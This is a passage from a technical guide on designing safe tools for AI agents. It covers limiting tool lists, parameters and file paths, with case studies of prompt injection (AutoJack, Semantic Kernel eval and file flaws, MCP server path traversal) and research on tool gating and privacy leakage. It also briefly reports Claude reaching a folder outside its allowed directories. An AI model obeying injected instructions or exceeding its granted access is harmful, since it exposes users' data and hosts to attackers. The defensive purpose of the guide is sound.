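`send_email` can do far more than the agent needs, which is to send a customer another copy of a receipt. The shop could register this instead:

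```python
@function_tool
def resend_receipt(order_id: str) -> str:
    """Send the receipt for an order to the customer who placed it."""
    order = db.get_order(order_id)
    send_email(order.customer_email, receipt(order))
    return "Receipt sent."
```

The second-to-last line is the old receipt line, so each receipt can go only to the customer who placed the order. An attacker could still make the agent send a customer the same receipt fifty times, so the shop would want to limit how many times the agent can send each receipt.

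The nightly job can still call `save_report`, and employees can still delete accounts through the admin page. If customers often ask to close their accounts, the developer could give the agent a small tool that files a request for an employee to handle.

These answers apply to only one agent. A staff agent that draws sales charts has some use for saving files but none for `resend_receipt`. The shop should therefore keep a separate list for each agent.

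### AutoJack: reaching more than the tool list shows

Reading a function's code doesn't always show what it can reach. In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, which is a Microsoft Research interface for building and trying out agents. The demonstration agent only opened and summarised web pages, but AutoGen Studio was running on the same machine and included a service that could start other programs.

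The service accepted connections that appeared to come from its own machine, on the assumption that only the developer's software could make them. But the agent's browser was on the same machine, so when the agent opened a hostile page, a script in the page could connect too. The service required no login and started whatever program the script named, so the attacker's program ran with the developer's permissions.

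The agent didn't need a tool for starting programs, so a review of its tools could easily have missed the danger. The model's judgement wouldn't have helped much either, because a user could have asked for a summary of the page in good faith, and the browser ran the script on its own once the page was open.

Few people were at risk, because Microsoft never included the affected code in a packaged release. Only developers who built AutoGen Studio from source during a certain period had the flaw, and the maintainers have since fixed it. But many developers run databases and test tools on their own machines without a password, and an agent with a browser might reach those too. Microsoft recommends requiring a login even for local services, and running the browsing agent under a separate user account, in a container or on a virtual machine.

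This matters at the shop if customers ask where their parcels are. A tool that sends a tracking number to the courier's own interface would answer them. A tool that opens any tracking link would too, but it would put a browser on the shop's server.

### Showing a tool only when the task needs it

A fixed list gives the agent the same tools for every request, which is often too many for one and too few for another. When Wu and colleagues tried to repair the skills they had tested by removing the excessive actions, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked, because an action that is excessive for one request may be the purpose of another.

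Putting a condition in front of each action, such as "only if the user asked to send the report", worked better. All 249 tasks then worked, and cases of an action going beyond the request fell from 472 to 54. Some cases remained partly because the conditions are plain-language instructions, which the model sometimes overlooked.

Risk-Aware Causal Gating, the method that Iyer and Suresh Babu propose, puts the condition in ordinary code. Before each step, it works out which tools the model may see. A tool with some risk appears only if two things are true:

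- It is the next step on the best path from the current situation to the user's goal.
- Every authorisation it needs is already on record, and a trusted source put it there.

Trusted sources include a user's confirmation or a check by the system. Text from an email or a web page doesn't count.

For this to work, someone has to describe each tool in advance, including what it needs, what it produces, which authorisations it requires and how risky it is. Reading is low risk, reversible changes are medium, and anything that is irreversible, visible to outsiders or moves money is high. In doubtful cases, the tool gets the higher rating. The method then gives each path to the goal a score and picks the lowest:

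```text
score(path) = total cost of its steps + λ × total risk of its steps

risk: low = 0, medium = 1, high = 4
```

In the tests, each step adds 1 to a path's score, and the developer chooses λ to set how much weight risk gets. The method picks the path with the lowest score. Suppose a shortcut has one high-risk step and a detour has three low-risk steps. The shortcut scores 1 + 4λ and the detour scores 3, so the method takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.5 and the detour when λ is above 0.5. At the recommended value of 2, the shortcut scores 9, so the method takes the detour.

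If the best path leads to a tool that lacks authorisation, the method hides that tool and shows one that could obtain authorisation, such as a request for confirmation. If there is no such tool, it stops and requests human intervention.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this on simulated tasks with 100 tools for email, calendars and files. Their test agent was a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the tool it needed, which is the worst case. The table shows how different ways of choosing the visible tools compare:

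| What the agent sees | Risky tools visible, on average | Injections that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten tools that best match the request's words | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools that could run at this point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Only the next tool the task needs | 0.20 | 25% |
| The same, with risk scores and authorisation (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five arrangements. Most of the improvement comes from asking whether the task needs the tool, which cuts the visible risky tools from 26 to 0.2. Choosing tools by their resemblance to the request does much worse, because an attacker's target, such as `send_email`, often looks relevant. With a badly chosen λ of 0.5, the method picked shortcuts but did not show the agent the tools on them, so the agent completed only 89% of the tasks.

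The 25% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had given a dangerous shortcut to 20 of the 80 tasks made for the safety test. They repeated the comparison with seven real models, and each time the rate fell from exactly 25% to 0%. So every model made the dangerous call whenever it could see the tool, which is surprising given how well recent models resist injections. The set-up may explain this, because it forced the model to pick a tool where possible, and a model that saw only the dangerous one may have had no way to decline.

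The protection fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation. When injected text could write one into the record, the attack success rate rose back to 25%, the same as without the gate. Some of the benchmark's own authorisations also seem too easy to obtain. An agent that has read a file gets approval to delete it. Reading an email can confirm the recipient of the next one, so in a real mailbox an attacker might get an address confirmed just by sending an email.

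The gate also doesn't limit how the agent uses a tool once it is visible. If an employee has approved a refund of £20, the model could still request £2,000 unless something else checks the amount. The program also has to refuse calls to hidden tools, because if it only leaves them out of the schemas, the model could still call one by name.

A full version of this method would be too much work for the shop's five functions, but the useful part is simple enough to copy. The program can leave the payment tool unregistered until the admin page has recorded an approval for that order, and make sure that nothing the model reads or writes can create that record.

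### A general shell instead of many tools

Some developers think this narrowing is a mistake. They would rather give the agent a shell, a program that runs almost any text command, inside a strong sandbox.

The cloud company Vercel did this with an internal agent that answers employees' questions about business data. *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes how Vercel cut the agent's tools from 17 to two, one that runs shell commands in a sandbox and one that queries the database. The agent then answered all five test questions instead of four, took an average of 77 seconds instead of 275, and used 37% fewer tokens. Five questions are very few, and the higher success rate comes from a single one. Still, a good model plausibly works better with familiar commands than with 17 tools it has never seen.

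There is also a security argument for giving the agent a shell instead of many narrow tools. Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* describes the approach as trusting the model's reasoning but not the environment where its commands run. Every narrow tool is code on the host, and ToFu's tests found bugs in many such tools. With a shell, the developer can concentrate on one boundary, which specialists usually maintain. If the sandbox contains only copies of harmless files and has no network connection, even a model that follows every injected instruction can't do much.

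OWASP, by contrast, advises avoiding open-ended tools such as a shell wherever possible. If an agent has to write a file, a tool that only writes that file gives an attacker far fewer options than a shell, which can also run any other command. This advice is clearly right for a shell on the host, but whether it applies in a sandbox depends on what the developer has put inside and what can get in or out.

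In Vercel's own agent, the database tool stayed separate from the shell because the business data was outside the sandbox, so isolating the shell didn't limit which data the agent could query. Errico and colleagues criticise a similar tool in Snowflake's official server, which accepts any SQL query, and would replace it with tools like `get_revenue_for_month`, which run a query that the company's data team has already reviewed. Semantic Kernel also had a strong sandbox, but the attack used the function that transferred files out of it.

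*Testing if "bash is all you need"* describes a later test by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust, which was also less favourable to the shell. SQL was more direct and used fewer tokens for well-organised data, while the shell was better for exploring files and checking results. According to InfoQ (2026), Vercel has since released a version of its shell tool that can work on files held only in memory. This version suits an agent that only needs to search text.

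A sandboxed shell works well for reading, searching and calculating, as long as the developer would accept an attacker seeing everything in the sandbox. It can't replace a tool that changes something outside the sandbox. A refund, for example, has to reach a real bank account, so a function on the host has to send it, and that function should be narrow. The shop could put its product manuals in a sandbox with a shell and still offer `resend_receipt` as a separate tool.

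### Who answers for the defaults

Microsoft describes security as a "shared responsibility" in which its Agent Framework supplies the building blocks and developers validate inputs and configure tools. Tools don't require approval by default. Microsoft suggests that developers decide which tools need it based on each tool's side effects, how sensitive its data is, whether its effects can be reversed and how much it can affect at once.

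It makes sense to leave much of this to developers, because Microsoft can't know whether a function called `refund_order` pays out money or updates a test database, or whether a particular agent needs it. A framework that required approval for everything would also be tiresome, and developers would probably switch the approvals off.

That reasoning doesn't apply to functions that the framework's maintainers wrote. Microsoft knew that `DownloadFileAsync` wrote to the host's disk, and a developer who had added the plugin to run Python had no particular reason to suspect that it did. Defaults also affect far more people than advice does. When GitHub reduced its default to five groups, users who had never changed their settings got fewer tools without having to read anything.

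The case for safer defaults is even stronger when the user isn't a developer. Errico and colleagues point out that people now connect MCP servers to their own assistants without an engineer, and may not realise that this gives the agent access to everything the server offers. Errico and colleagues want a company's security staff to choose the servers and tools in advance. Someone using an assistant at home has no security staff, so in most cases the default alone determines what the agent can reach.

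A fair division of responsibility would assign framework and server authors whatever a fresh installation exposes, and developers whatever they add. AutoGen Studio is a harder case because its documentation presents it as a research prototype with defaults meant for quick experiments, and Microsoft advises people to run it only in isolation. That advice is reasonable, but it doesn't protect people who haven't read it.

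Even with good defaults, the shop's developer still has to check what each update registers, because the release notes may not mention it.

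## Deciding which parameters the model may set

A function can belong on the approved list and still have a parameter that the model shouldn't set. If the shop registers `refund_order(customer_id, order_id, amount)` as it stands, a customer signed in to account 17 can ask for a refund to account 18, and the code will accept whichever `customer_id` the model passes. The agent may well need to give refunds, but it doesn't need to choose the account, because the shop already knows from the login which customer is signed in.

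### Three kinds of parameter

For each parameter, the developer can ask where a careful programmer would get the value.

Sometimes only the conversation contains the information needed to choose a parameter's value. If a customer tells a shop that their kettle arrived dented, someone has to work out that they mean order 48213. The shop wants a language model to do this kind of work, so the model has to set `order_id`.

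The application should fill in other values itself, because it already has them from the session, the server's record of who is signed in. These values include the user's identity, the tenant (on software shared by many companies, the company the user belongs to), credentials and, often, the destination of whatever the function sends. Credentials should also be kept from the model because it would have to read a password to pass it on, and anything it has read can turn up in a reply or in another tool's arguments.

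Some values never change, such as the currency or the shop's own email address. They should be constants in the code.

| Value | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| Search words for `search_orders` | The model |
| Order to refund | The model, limited to the customer's own orders |
| Amount to refund | The model, up to a limit from the stored order |
| Customer to refund | The session |
| Address for a receipt | The stored order |
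| Sender's address, currency | Constants |

The model can override a default value in the function's signature. If a programmer gave `search_orders` an optional parameter, `include_deleted=False`, the model can change it after registration, even if no caller ever has. In one example from Pydantic's *Function Tools*, part of the documentation for the Python framework Pydantic AI, a field with the default value 3.14 appears in the schema next to the required ones. A value that the model must not change belongs inside the function's body, or in a small wrapper function that the developer registers instead.

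### Keeping a parameter out of the schema

Frameworks normally describe every parameter of a registered function to the model in a schema, but they leave out a parameter that carries information from the application. The application provides an object when it starts the agent, and the framework passes that object to the function at each call.

| Framework | Hidden parameter | How the application supplies the data |
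|---|---|---|
| LangChain | `ToolRuntime` | A context object with each run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `RunContextWrapper` | `context=` in `Runner.run` |
| Pydantic AI | `RunContext` | `deps=` in the agent's run method |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) | `ToolContext` | `user_id=` and `session_id=` in `run_async` |

According to Google, a function in ADK gets the object by declaring a parameter named `tool_context`. The other three frameworks work similarly, but the details can matter.

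LangChain recommends its context for user IDs and session details, which shouldn't change during a conversation. The same `ToolRuntime` object gives a function access to the conversation's state, which includes the message history and can be updated by other tools. A developer should take the customer's identity from the context, since a value in the state may have originally come from the model.

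OpenAI's *Context management* explains that the OpenAI Agents SDK never sends its context object to the model. But the model does receive whatever the function returns. In OpenAI's example, a tool reads the user's name from the context and includes it in its output. Returning a name is harmless, but a function that returned the whole context for debugging could also give the model any credentials in it.

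The application also has to fill the object from a trustworthy source. If the chat page sends a `customer_id` with each message and the server copies it without checking it against the logged-in user, anyone who edits the request can still choose the account.

### Rewriting `refund_order`

Here is the function as the shop might first register it, using the OpenAI Agents SDK:

```python
@function_tool
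def refund_order(customer_id: int, order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund an order."""
    db.record_refund(order_id, amount)
    payments.send(customer_id, amount)
    return "Refund sent."
```

Nothing in this code connects the customer to the order or the order to the amount. The returns page used to do that. A safer version takes the customer from the session and the limit from the stored order:

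```python
@dataclass
class Session:
    customer_id: int    # set by the login code

@function_tool
def refund_order(
    ctx: RunContextWrapper[Session], order_id: str, pence: int
) -> str:
    """Refund some or all of one of the customer's own orders."""
    with db.transaction():
        order = db.lock_order(order_id, ctx.context.customer_id)
        if order is None:
            return "No such order."
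        if not 0 < pence <= order.paid - order.refunded:
            return "The shop can't refund that amount."
        db.record_refund(order, pence)
        payments.send(order.customer_id, pence)
    return "Refund sent."
```

The schema now contains only `order_id` and `pence`. The database looks for an order that has this ID and belongs to this customer. If the order belongs to someone else, the model gets the same answer as if the order didn't exist, so nobody can use the tool to find out which order IDs are real.

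If the customer paid £40 and has already been refunded £15, the limit is £25 (2,500 pence), so a request for £2,000 fails. The lower limit matters too, because some payment systems might treat a negative refund as a charge.

The lock is needed because a model can request several calls at once, and Pydantic AI, for example, runs them concurrently by default. Without a lock, two calls to refund £25 could both read £25 remaining before either recorded its refund. Pydantic AI's `sequential` setting makes a tool run alone, but only within one run, so it doesn't cover calls from a second chat window the customer may have open.

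At worst, an injected instruction can now refund the signed-in customer's own orders in full. Most outsiders would gain nothing from that, but the customer would, and can type anything into the chat, so it is still worth having an employee approve refunds. If the shop only refunds whole orders, it can also remove the `pence` parameter and read the amount from the database.

When staff use the agent, the session identifies an employee rather than a customer. The function still doesn't need a `customer_id` parameter, because the stored order shows who paid.

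Pydantic AI lets developers put such checks in a separate function, which runs after the framework has checked the arguments' types and before the tool itself runs. Pydantic's *Advanced Tool Features* shows a check for a money-transfer tool that rejects any amount above a limit the application set for that run, and sends amounts over 100 to a person for approval. The limit is checked first, so nobody has to review transfers that exceed it. Checks placed inside `refund_order` instead have the advantage of also applying when the shop's other code calls it.

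### Narrowing the values the model does choose

A type alone restricts very little. Declaring `pence` an integer excludes words but still allows 200,000. A range is more useful, and Microsoft recommends limits on numbers, dates and the length of strings.

An enumeration, a fixed list of options, narrows a parameter much further. Suppose the agent can forward complaints within the shop. The tool could take a `department` instead of an email address, accept only "warehouse" or "accounts", and look up the address itself. An injected instruction could then make the agent send a complaint to the wrong department, but not to a stranger.

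Each customer has a different list of orders, and order numbers are easy to guess, since anyone who has 48213 can try 48214. The shop could use opaque identifiers instead. `search_orders` would return a label such as `order-a`, and the program would keep a private record of which order each label stands for in this session. `refund_order` would accept only labels in that record. This comes close to Hardy's capabilities, because the model can refer only to orders that the program has already given it. The protection comes from the private record, not from labels that are hard to guess. If the shop used long random numbers that worked in every session, an attacker could still put one in a delivery note.

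Developers should include these limits in the schema, because a model will probably make fewer mistakes if it has the list of options. But the model's output may still not match the schema. Some providers offer a strict mode, which prevents a model from generating arguments that don't fit. OpenAI turns it on automatically for compatible schemas, while Anthropic and Mistral leave it off unless the developer asks for it. Other providers ignore the setting, and some schemas can't be expressed in strict form. Pydantic therefore advises developers to treat the setting as a request.

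The framework may not check the arguments either. Pydantic AI normally checks them, but not if a developer writes the schema by hand with `Tool.from_schema`. In the documentation's example, the schema describes a tool that adds two integers, but the function applies Python's `+` to whatever it receives. Given the strings "1" and "2", it would return "12".

A schema that describes `order_id` as a string is the same for every customer, so even when enforced, it can't exclude other people's orders. A developer could generate a new schema for each run that lists only the current customer's orders, and Pydantic AI supports this. The function or the dispatcher would still have to check the value against that list before acting on it.

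### Strings that another program interprets

Some strings satisfy every rule about type and length but are still dangerous, because the function inserts them into a query, a command or a line of code. CVE-2026-26030, the second Semantic Kernel flaw, worked this way.

Microsoft demonstrated the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls `search_hotels` with `city="Paris"`. The framework first narrows the hotels down to that city and then ranks them by how closely they match the request. For the first step, it wrote a short piece of Python as text and ran it with `eval`:

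```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

The framework copied the city between the quotation marks without changing it. If the city were L'Aquila, in Italy, the apostrophe would end the string, and Python would try to read the rest of the name as code. This would only cause an error, but an attacker could supply a value in which the rest was working code, and the host would run it. Both values satisfy the schema, which only required a string.

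The framework's developers had anticipated this risk. Before running the text, the framework checked that it was a single lambda expression (a small unnamed function) and that it contained no names from a blocklist of dangerous ones. It then ran the expression without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past all of this:

- A lambda expression can contain harmful code and still be a valid lambda expression.
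- The blocklist lacked several names that an attacker could use to load and run other code.
- Removing the built-in functions didn't help, because code can start from an ordinary value and follow Python's links between types until it reaches something dangerous.

The check also overlooked one way of writing names, so an attacker could have used even some of the blocked ones.

One omission from a blocklist is enough for an attack, and Python offers many ways to write the same thing. If an allowlist omits a harmless operation, someone's search stops working, and developers can add it when that person complains.

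The repaired version uses allowlists to limit a filter to safe constructs such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. The filter may call only approved functions, and the only bare name it may use is the lambda's own parameter. Microsoft also kept a blocklist of dangerous attributes. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Semantic-Kernel package* describes the linked code change only as blocking dangerous attribute names, so a reader of that entry alone might think Microsoft had just extended the old list.

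These layers limit what an attacker can do after a value has become code. Microsoft's source code now also turns the value into a properly quoted Python string before inserting it, so that L'Aquila stays the name of a city. A developer who writes a similar search can avoid generating code altogether:

```python
matches = [hotel for hotel in hotels if hotel.city == city]
```

Like a parameterised query, this line keeps the value separate from the code. The developer could also follow Microsoft's general advice to use allowlists for arguments, and accept only cities where the company has hotels, which would catch misspellings too.

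The flaw affects applications that search Semantic Kernel's in-memory store with the default filter. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) lists 1.39.4 as the first fixed Python version, so a developer who had updated to 1.39.3 because of the file-transfer flaw was still exposed to this one. The workaround in the record, for anyone who can't update, is to avoid using the in-memory store in production.

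### What arguments reveal to a tool's operator

An argument can also do harm by revealing too much to the tool's operator. Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather near their oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The weather service needs only the city. If the model passes the centre's full name and address, a company the user has never dealt with learns that they may have cancer.

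For *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal information and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls contained sensitive information that the tool didn't need. When a user wanted to ask their manager for a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks in the email.

Li and Xu then explicitly told the models to disclose as little as possible. This reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may disclose less.

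ToolMinimize, the program that Li and Xu built in response, sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites arguments before they leave. It first looks for sensitive items and gives each call a privacy cost:

```text
privacy cost = sum of S × E × N over all sensitive items in the call

S: sensitivity of the item, from 1 to 4
E: exposure, from 0.2 (a tool on the user's own device)
   to 1.0 (an outside company with no contract)
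N: 1 if the tool doesn't need the item, 0 if it does
```

In the weather example, the cancer centre's name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode have 3 each. The service is an outside company, so the cost is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. After ToolMinimize replaces the location with "New York, NY", the cost is 0.

ToolMinimize can replace a value with a less specific one, delete an optional field, insert an invented value in the right format, or shorten a value, for example by rounding GPS coordinates. It uses the tool's schema to determine what information the tool needs. Developers can mark necessary information in the schema. Otherwise, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. It also has special rules for common kinds of tools, such as calendars.

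On 307 calls from the three models, ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. It typically took less than two milliseconds per call. On 25 real MCP schemas, none of which had the special marks, the reduction was 79%.

These percentages count only the items that ToolMinimize detected. In its standard configuration, it found about 44% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and an optional language-analysis library raised this to 74%. The standard configuration also treats the whole body of an email as necessary, so it could assign the message about panic attacks a privacy cost of zero. An option to have a language model judge each item separately handles such cases but adds about 0.8 seconds per call. Li and Xu don't claim to stop prompt injection, and an attacker can get a secret past ToolMinimize by splitting it across several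 fields.

A developer can prevent some of this when designing the tool. A weather tool with a free-text `location` parameter can pass on a hospital's address. Replacing it with a `city` parameter, checked against a list of cities, prevents that. Free text is harder to avoid in emails and searches, so a program like ToolMinimize is more useful there.

### Valid arguments that are still wrong

Li and Xu report that all 307 rewritten calls remained valid, meaning their arguments still fitted the schema and included everything marked as necessary. When they ran 20 rewritten scenarios against simulated services, only 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were requests for directions, from which ToolMinimize had removed sensitive addresses that the users were asking about.

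The rewritten `refund_order` has a similar limitation. Suppose a customer bought two £40 kettles in separate orders and one arrived broken. If the model picks the wrong order, the call still passes every check, because the order belongs to this customer and the amount is within the limit. Text in a delivery note could also lead the model to pick the wrong order. Restricting the parameters confines the mistake to the customer's own orders, but the code can't check which kettle was broken.

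The customer can, so the shop could show them the order and ask them to confirm it before issuing the refund. The program should take the details for that message from the database, because if the model wrote the message, it could describe one kettle and refund the other.

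## Limiting the file paths a tool can touch

A tool that accepts any file path gives the model much more power than one that accepts any order number, even though both are strings. The shop's staff agent, which draws sales charts, has some use for `save_report(path, text)`. If the shop registers that function unchanged, the model can write any text to any file that the agent's process can change.

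### Why a path is such a powerful argument

Computers run the contents of some files automatically. On Windows, these include files in the Startup folder, which the attack on Semantic Kernel used. On a Mac, a short file in the LaunchAgents folder can start a program at every login. In *EscapeRoute*, an account by the security company Cymulate of two flaws, Beber used an agent's file tool to write such a file, and the Calculator opened at the next login. Beber also mentions cron jobs, which Unix systems run on a schedule, and system libraries, which other programs load.

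Developers' tools add more places where writing a file can lead to running code. Git, which keeps the history of a software project, has a configuration file in each project that can contain commands Git runs when somebody adds a file. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes an initial idea of planting a script that Git runs directly. That wouldn't work, because the script needs permission to execute and the agent's file tools didn't set it. The configuration file needed no such permission, so a tool that can only write plain text was enough to make Git run commands.

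Other files are dangerous to read, such as SSH keys and saved passwords.

Some files configure the agent itself. The filesystem MCP server, which gives agents tools for reading and writing files, gets its settings from a JSON file that lists the directories the server may access and the command that starts it. If the agent could write to that file, an injected instruction could make it add the whole disk to the list or replace the command with another program, and the change would take effect the next time the server starts.

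### Four paths for `save_report`

Suppose the shop wants the agent to save reports only in `/srv/shop/reports`. The program puts this folder in front of any path that doesn't begin with a slash, then checks whether the result starts with the text `/srv/shop/reports`. All four of these paths pass:

| Path from the model | Where the text would go | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `june.txt` | `/srv/shop/reports/june.txt` | Nothing, since this is allowed |
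| `../jobs/nightly.py` | `/srv/shop/jobs/nightly.py` | Working out the absolute path |
| `/srv/shop/reports-staff/pay.txt` | The same path | Comparing whole folder names |
| `latest.txt` | `/srv/shop/jobs/nightly.py` | Following links |

In the reports folder, `latest.txt` is a symbolic link, an entry that points to another file. It points to the nightly job's script, so a program that writes to `latest.txt` changes the script instead.

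This version refuses all three bad paths:

```python
REPORTS = Path("/srv/shop/reports").resolve()

def save_report(path: str, text: str) -> str:
    target = (REPORTS / path).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        return "The shop can't save a report there."
    target.write_text(text)
    return "Report saved."
```

Python's `resolve()` returns the absolute path after following any symbolic links. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so `/srv/shop/reports/../jobs/nightly.py` becomes `/srv/shop/jobs/nightly.py`. The link `latest.txt` resolves to the same path, which is outside the reports folder.

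`is_relative_to` then compares the two paths one folder name at a time. `reports-staff` starts with the same letters as `reports` but is a different name, so the function rejects the third path.

The function must call `resolve()` before it compares the paths. Otherwise, the comparison would accept `/srv/shop/reports/../jobs/nightly.py`, because its first three names match the allowed directory. The function must also write to `target`, the path it checked, rather than to the original `path`.

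The code follows links in both the requested path and the path of the allowed folder. On a Mac, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If the code followed links in only one of the two paths, it would refuse files that are in the allowed folder.

Refusing any path that contains `..` would miss two of the three bad paths. Microsoft therefore advises developers to check that a path is within an allowed directory. Lists of forbidden paths are even less reliable on Windows, because one file can have many names. Microsoft's *File path formats on Windows systems* shows six different paths to the same file, some of which use the machine's own network name. Windows also treats capital and lowercase letters as the same, and usually drops a full stop at the end of a name.

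### Between the check and the write

The improved `save_report` is still vulnerable because it checks the path on one line and opens the file on another. Suppose the model passes `charts/june.txt`, and `charts` is an ordinary folder during the check. If another program replaces that folder with a link to `/srv/shop/jobs` before the function opens the file, the function writes the report among the nightly job's scripts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

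The gap between checking a path and opening the file may last only a fraction of a millisecond, and an attacker needs something that can change the folder at the right moment. If the agent already has an unrestricted shell on the host, the attacker doesn't need to exploit this gap. The gap matters more when the agent runs code in a sandbox that shares a folder with the host. That code can create links in the shared folder, and a function on the host may follow them to files that the sandbox can't reach. The Go Blog, from the developers of the programming language Go, mentions containers that share part of a disk in this way. It also describes an archive that contains a link, followed by a file whose path goes through that link.

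The remedy is to have the operating system check the path while it opens the file. The program first opens the allowed directory, then opens the file relative to that directory. Linux supports this through the `openat2` system call and its `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option. According to Ubuntu's manual page, the call fails with this option set if any part of the path leads out of the directory. The older `openat` also starts from an open directory, but it allows absolute paths and links that lead outside it, according to Go's proposal for a similar feature.

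Go has offered this protection on most systems since version 1.24, through `os.Root`, though Go's source code lists some exceptions. On Unix, changing a file's permissions, owner or timestamps is still subject to a race condition. When Go runs in a JavaScript environment, `os.Root` can't guarantee that any operation stays inside the directory.

Once the file is open, the program should keep using its file descriptor, the number that identifies the open file, rather than using the path again. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains that the descriptor still refers to the same file even if somebody later changes the path.

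None of this detects a hard link, which is a second name for a file rather than a pointer to another path. If someone has already created a hard link to the nightly script in the reports folder, there is no symbolic link to follow, and the path is inside the allowed directory.

### The same mistakes in published tools

Two of the example servers that MCP's developers maintain had path flaws like those in the shop's first version. These servers are meant as reference implementations, so other developers may have copied the flaws.

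The filesystem server used the plain text comparison. In Beber's demonstration, the developer had allowed `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, but the server also gave access to a neighbouring folder called `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes this as a "colliding path prefix".

The server checked where links led, but a mistake in its error handling undid the check. The server followed the link, found that the target was outside the allowed directories and raised an error. The code that caught this error was meant for new files, which can't be resolved because they don't exist yet. It checked only the folder that contained the requested path. The link was in an allowed folder, so the server accepted the request and opened the forbidden file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes this flaw.

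A developer could easily write the same bug, because any tool that creates files has to handle paths that don't exist yet. It is safer to use the fallback only when the error is that the file is missing, and to refuse the request after any other error.

The link attack also required someone to create the link. Beber created it from an ordinary user account on the same machine, while the server ran with higher privileges. An attacker who could only plant text in a document would have needed another tool to create the link, whereas the prefix flaw required only a suitable neighbouring folder.

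During the tests, Claude accessed a folder that wasn't on its list of allowed directories. It noticed only afterward, and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and the fix came out on 1 July. GitLab lists versions before 0.6.3 as affected, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and GCVE (2025) list versions before 0.6.4. All three list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so that is the safer version to look for.

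A developer could start the Git server with a `--repository` setting that named the one project the agent should use, but the server never compared this setting with the `repo_path` in a tool call. The model could choose any repository that the process could reach. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the repaired version resolves both paths, follows links and checks that the requested path is inside the configured repository.

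Most of the server's tools worked only on existing repositories, which kept them away from ordinary private folders. The `git_init` tool bypassed this limit because it could turn any folder into a repository. Cyata found that an agent could do this to a folder of SSH keys and then read the files with the other Git tools. The maintainers removed `git_init` because the server was only meant for existing repositories, and this also removed the need to check the tool's paths. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) gives 2025.9.25 as the first fixed version.

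A third flaw allowed a file path to be passed through a parameter that wasn't meant for one. `git_diff` takes the name of the version to compare, and the server passed this text directly to Git's command line. Git can interpret the text as an option, including one that writes the output to a file. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists `git_checkout` as having the same type of flaw. Checking `repo_path` wouldn't have helped, because the dangerous path was in another argument.

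Cyata reported the unchecked paths to Anthropic on 24 June 2025, and the next day the report was marked as informative rather than as a vulnerability. Anthropic reopened it a month later, after Cyata showed that the flaws could lead to code execution if the agent also had a file-writing tool. The remaining fixes came in version 2025.12.18.

Spring AI, a Java framework, had the same problem as these two servers. In May 2026, Spring announced that the framework had used file names influenced by a model without checking them. Spring's *CVE-2026-41863* (2026) warns that a malicious user could have written files outside the intended directory. A developer who accepts only a file name therefore still has to check that the name isn't a path.

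### What Semantic Kernel's check leaves to the developer

The repaired Semantic Kernel plugin turns uploads off by default and has separate lists of allowed directories for uploads and downloads, `AllowedUploadDirectories` and `AllowedDownloadDirectories`.

The path checks differ between the .NET and Python versions. Miggo reports that the Python version uses `os.path.realpath`, which follows links. The .NET version uses `Path.GetFullPath`. Microsoft's description of that method covers converting slashes, resolving `..` and removing certain trailing characters, but doesn't mention following links. A check that relied on this method alone would catch `../jobs/nightly.py` but not the link `latest.txt`.

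Grunkemeyer explains in *Normalized paths are tricky* that an older .NET security check also relied on `GetFullPath` and didn't cover other names for the same file. The .NET team knew this and considered it acceptable, because an administrator might have created the other name deliberately, for example to share one folder on an otherwise private disk. That reasoning is weaker if code written by a model can create links too.

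For Semantic Kernel, the risk is probably small. The download function saves ordinary files, not symbolic links, so an attacker would need another way to put a link in an allowed directory. A developer who gives the agent a way to do that, such as a shared folder, should add a check that follows links.

The check has to follow links in every part of a path, not just the last, because a link may be anywhere in it. The .NET Foundation's *PathNormalizer.cs*, a helper file from another .NET project, has a function that does this. If an error occurs, the function returns whatever it has resolved so far, and the comments warn against relying on it for security. A second function reports failure instead, which is safer, but its comments note that files may still change after the check. `GetFullPath` and `realpath` have the same problem because they return a path, not an open file.

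Microsoft describes how a path is checked against the allowed directories only as "directory allowlist matching". A developer can test this check by allowing a folder called `reports` and trying to save to `reports-staff`. It is useful to repeat the test after every update, and to test the other three paths from the table as well.

The developer also has to choose which directories the tool can touch. Allowing the application's own folder would make setup easy, but it might let an attacker replace the application's code or settings.

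### Separate limits for reading and writing

The names "upload" and "download" can be confusing because they describe the direction of the transfer, not its effect on the host's files. Uploading reads a file on the host, and downloading writes one. A developer who thinks of downloads as harmless may therefore allow writes, the more dangerous of the two operations.

An agent rarely needs to read and write in the same places. The shop's chart agent has to read sales figures and save charts. If it could also change the sales figures, an injected instruction could falsify next month's chart. If it could read all the files in the charts folder, including other employees' charts, it might reveal figures that the person asking shouldn't see.

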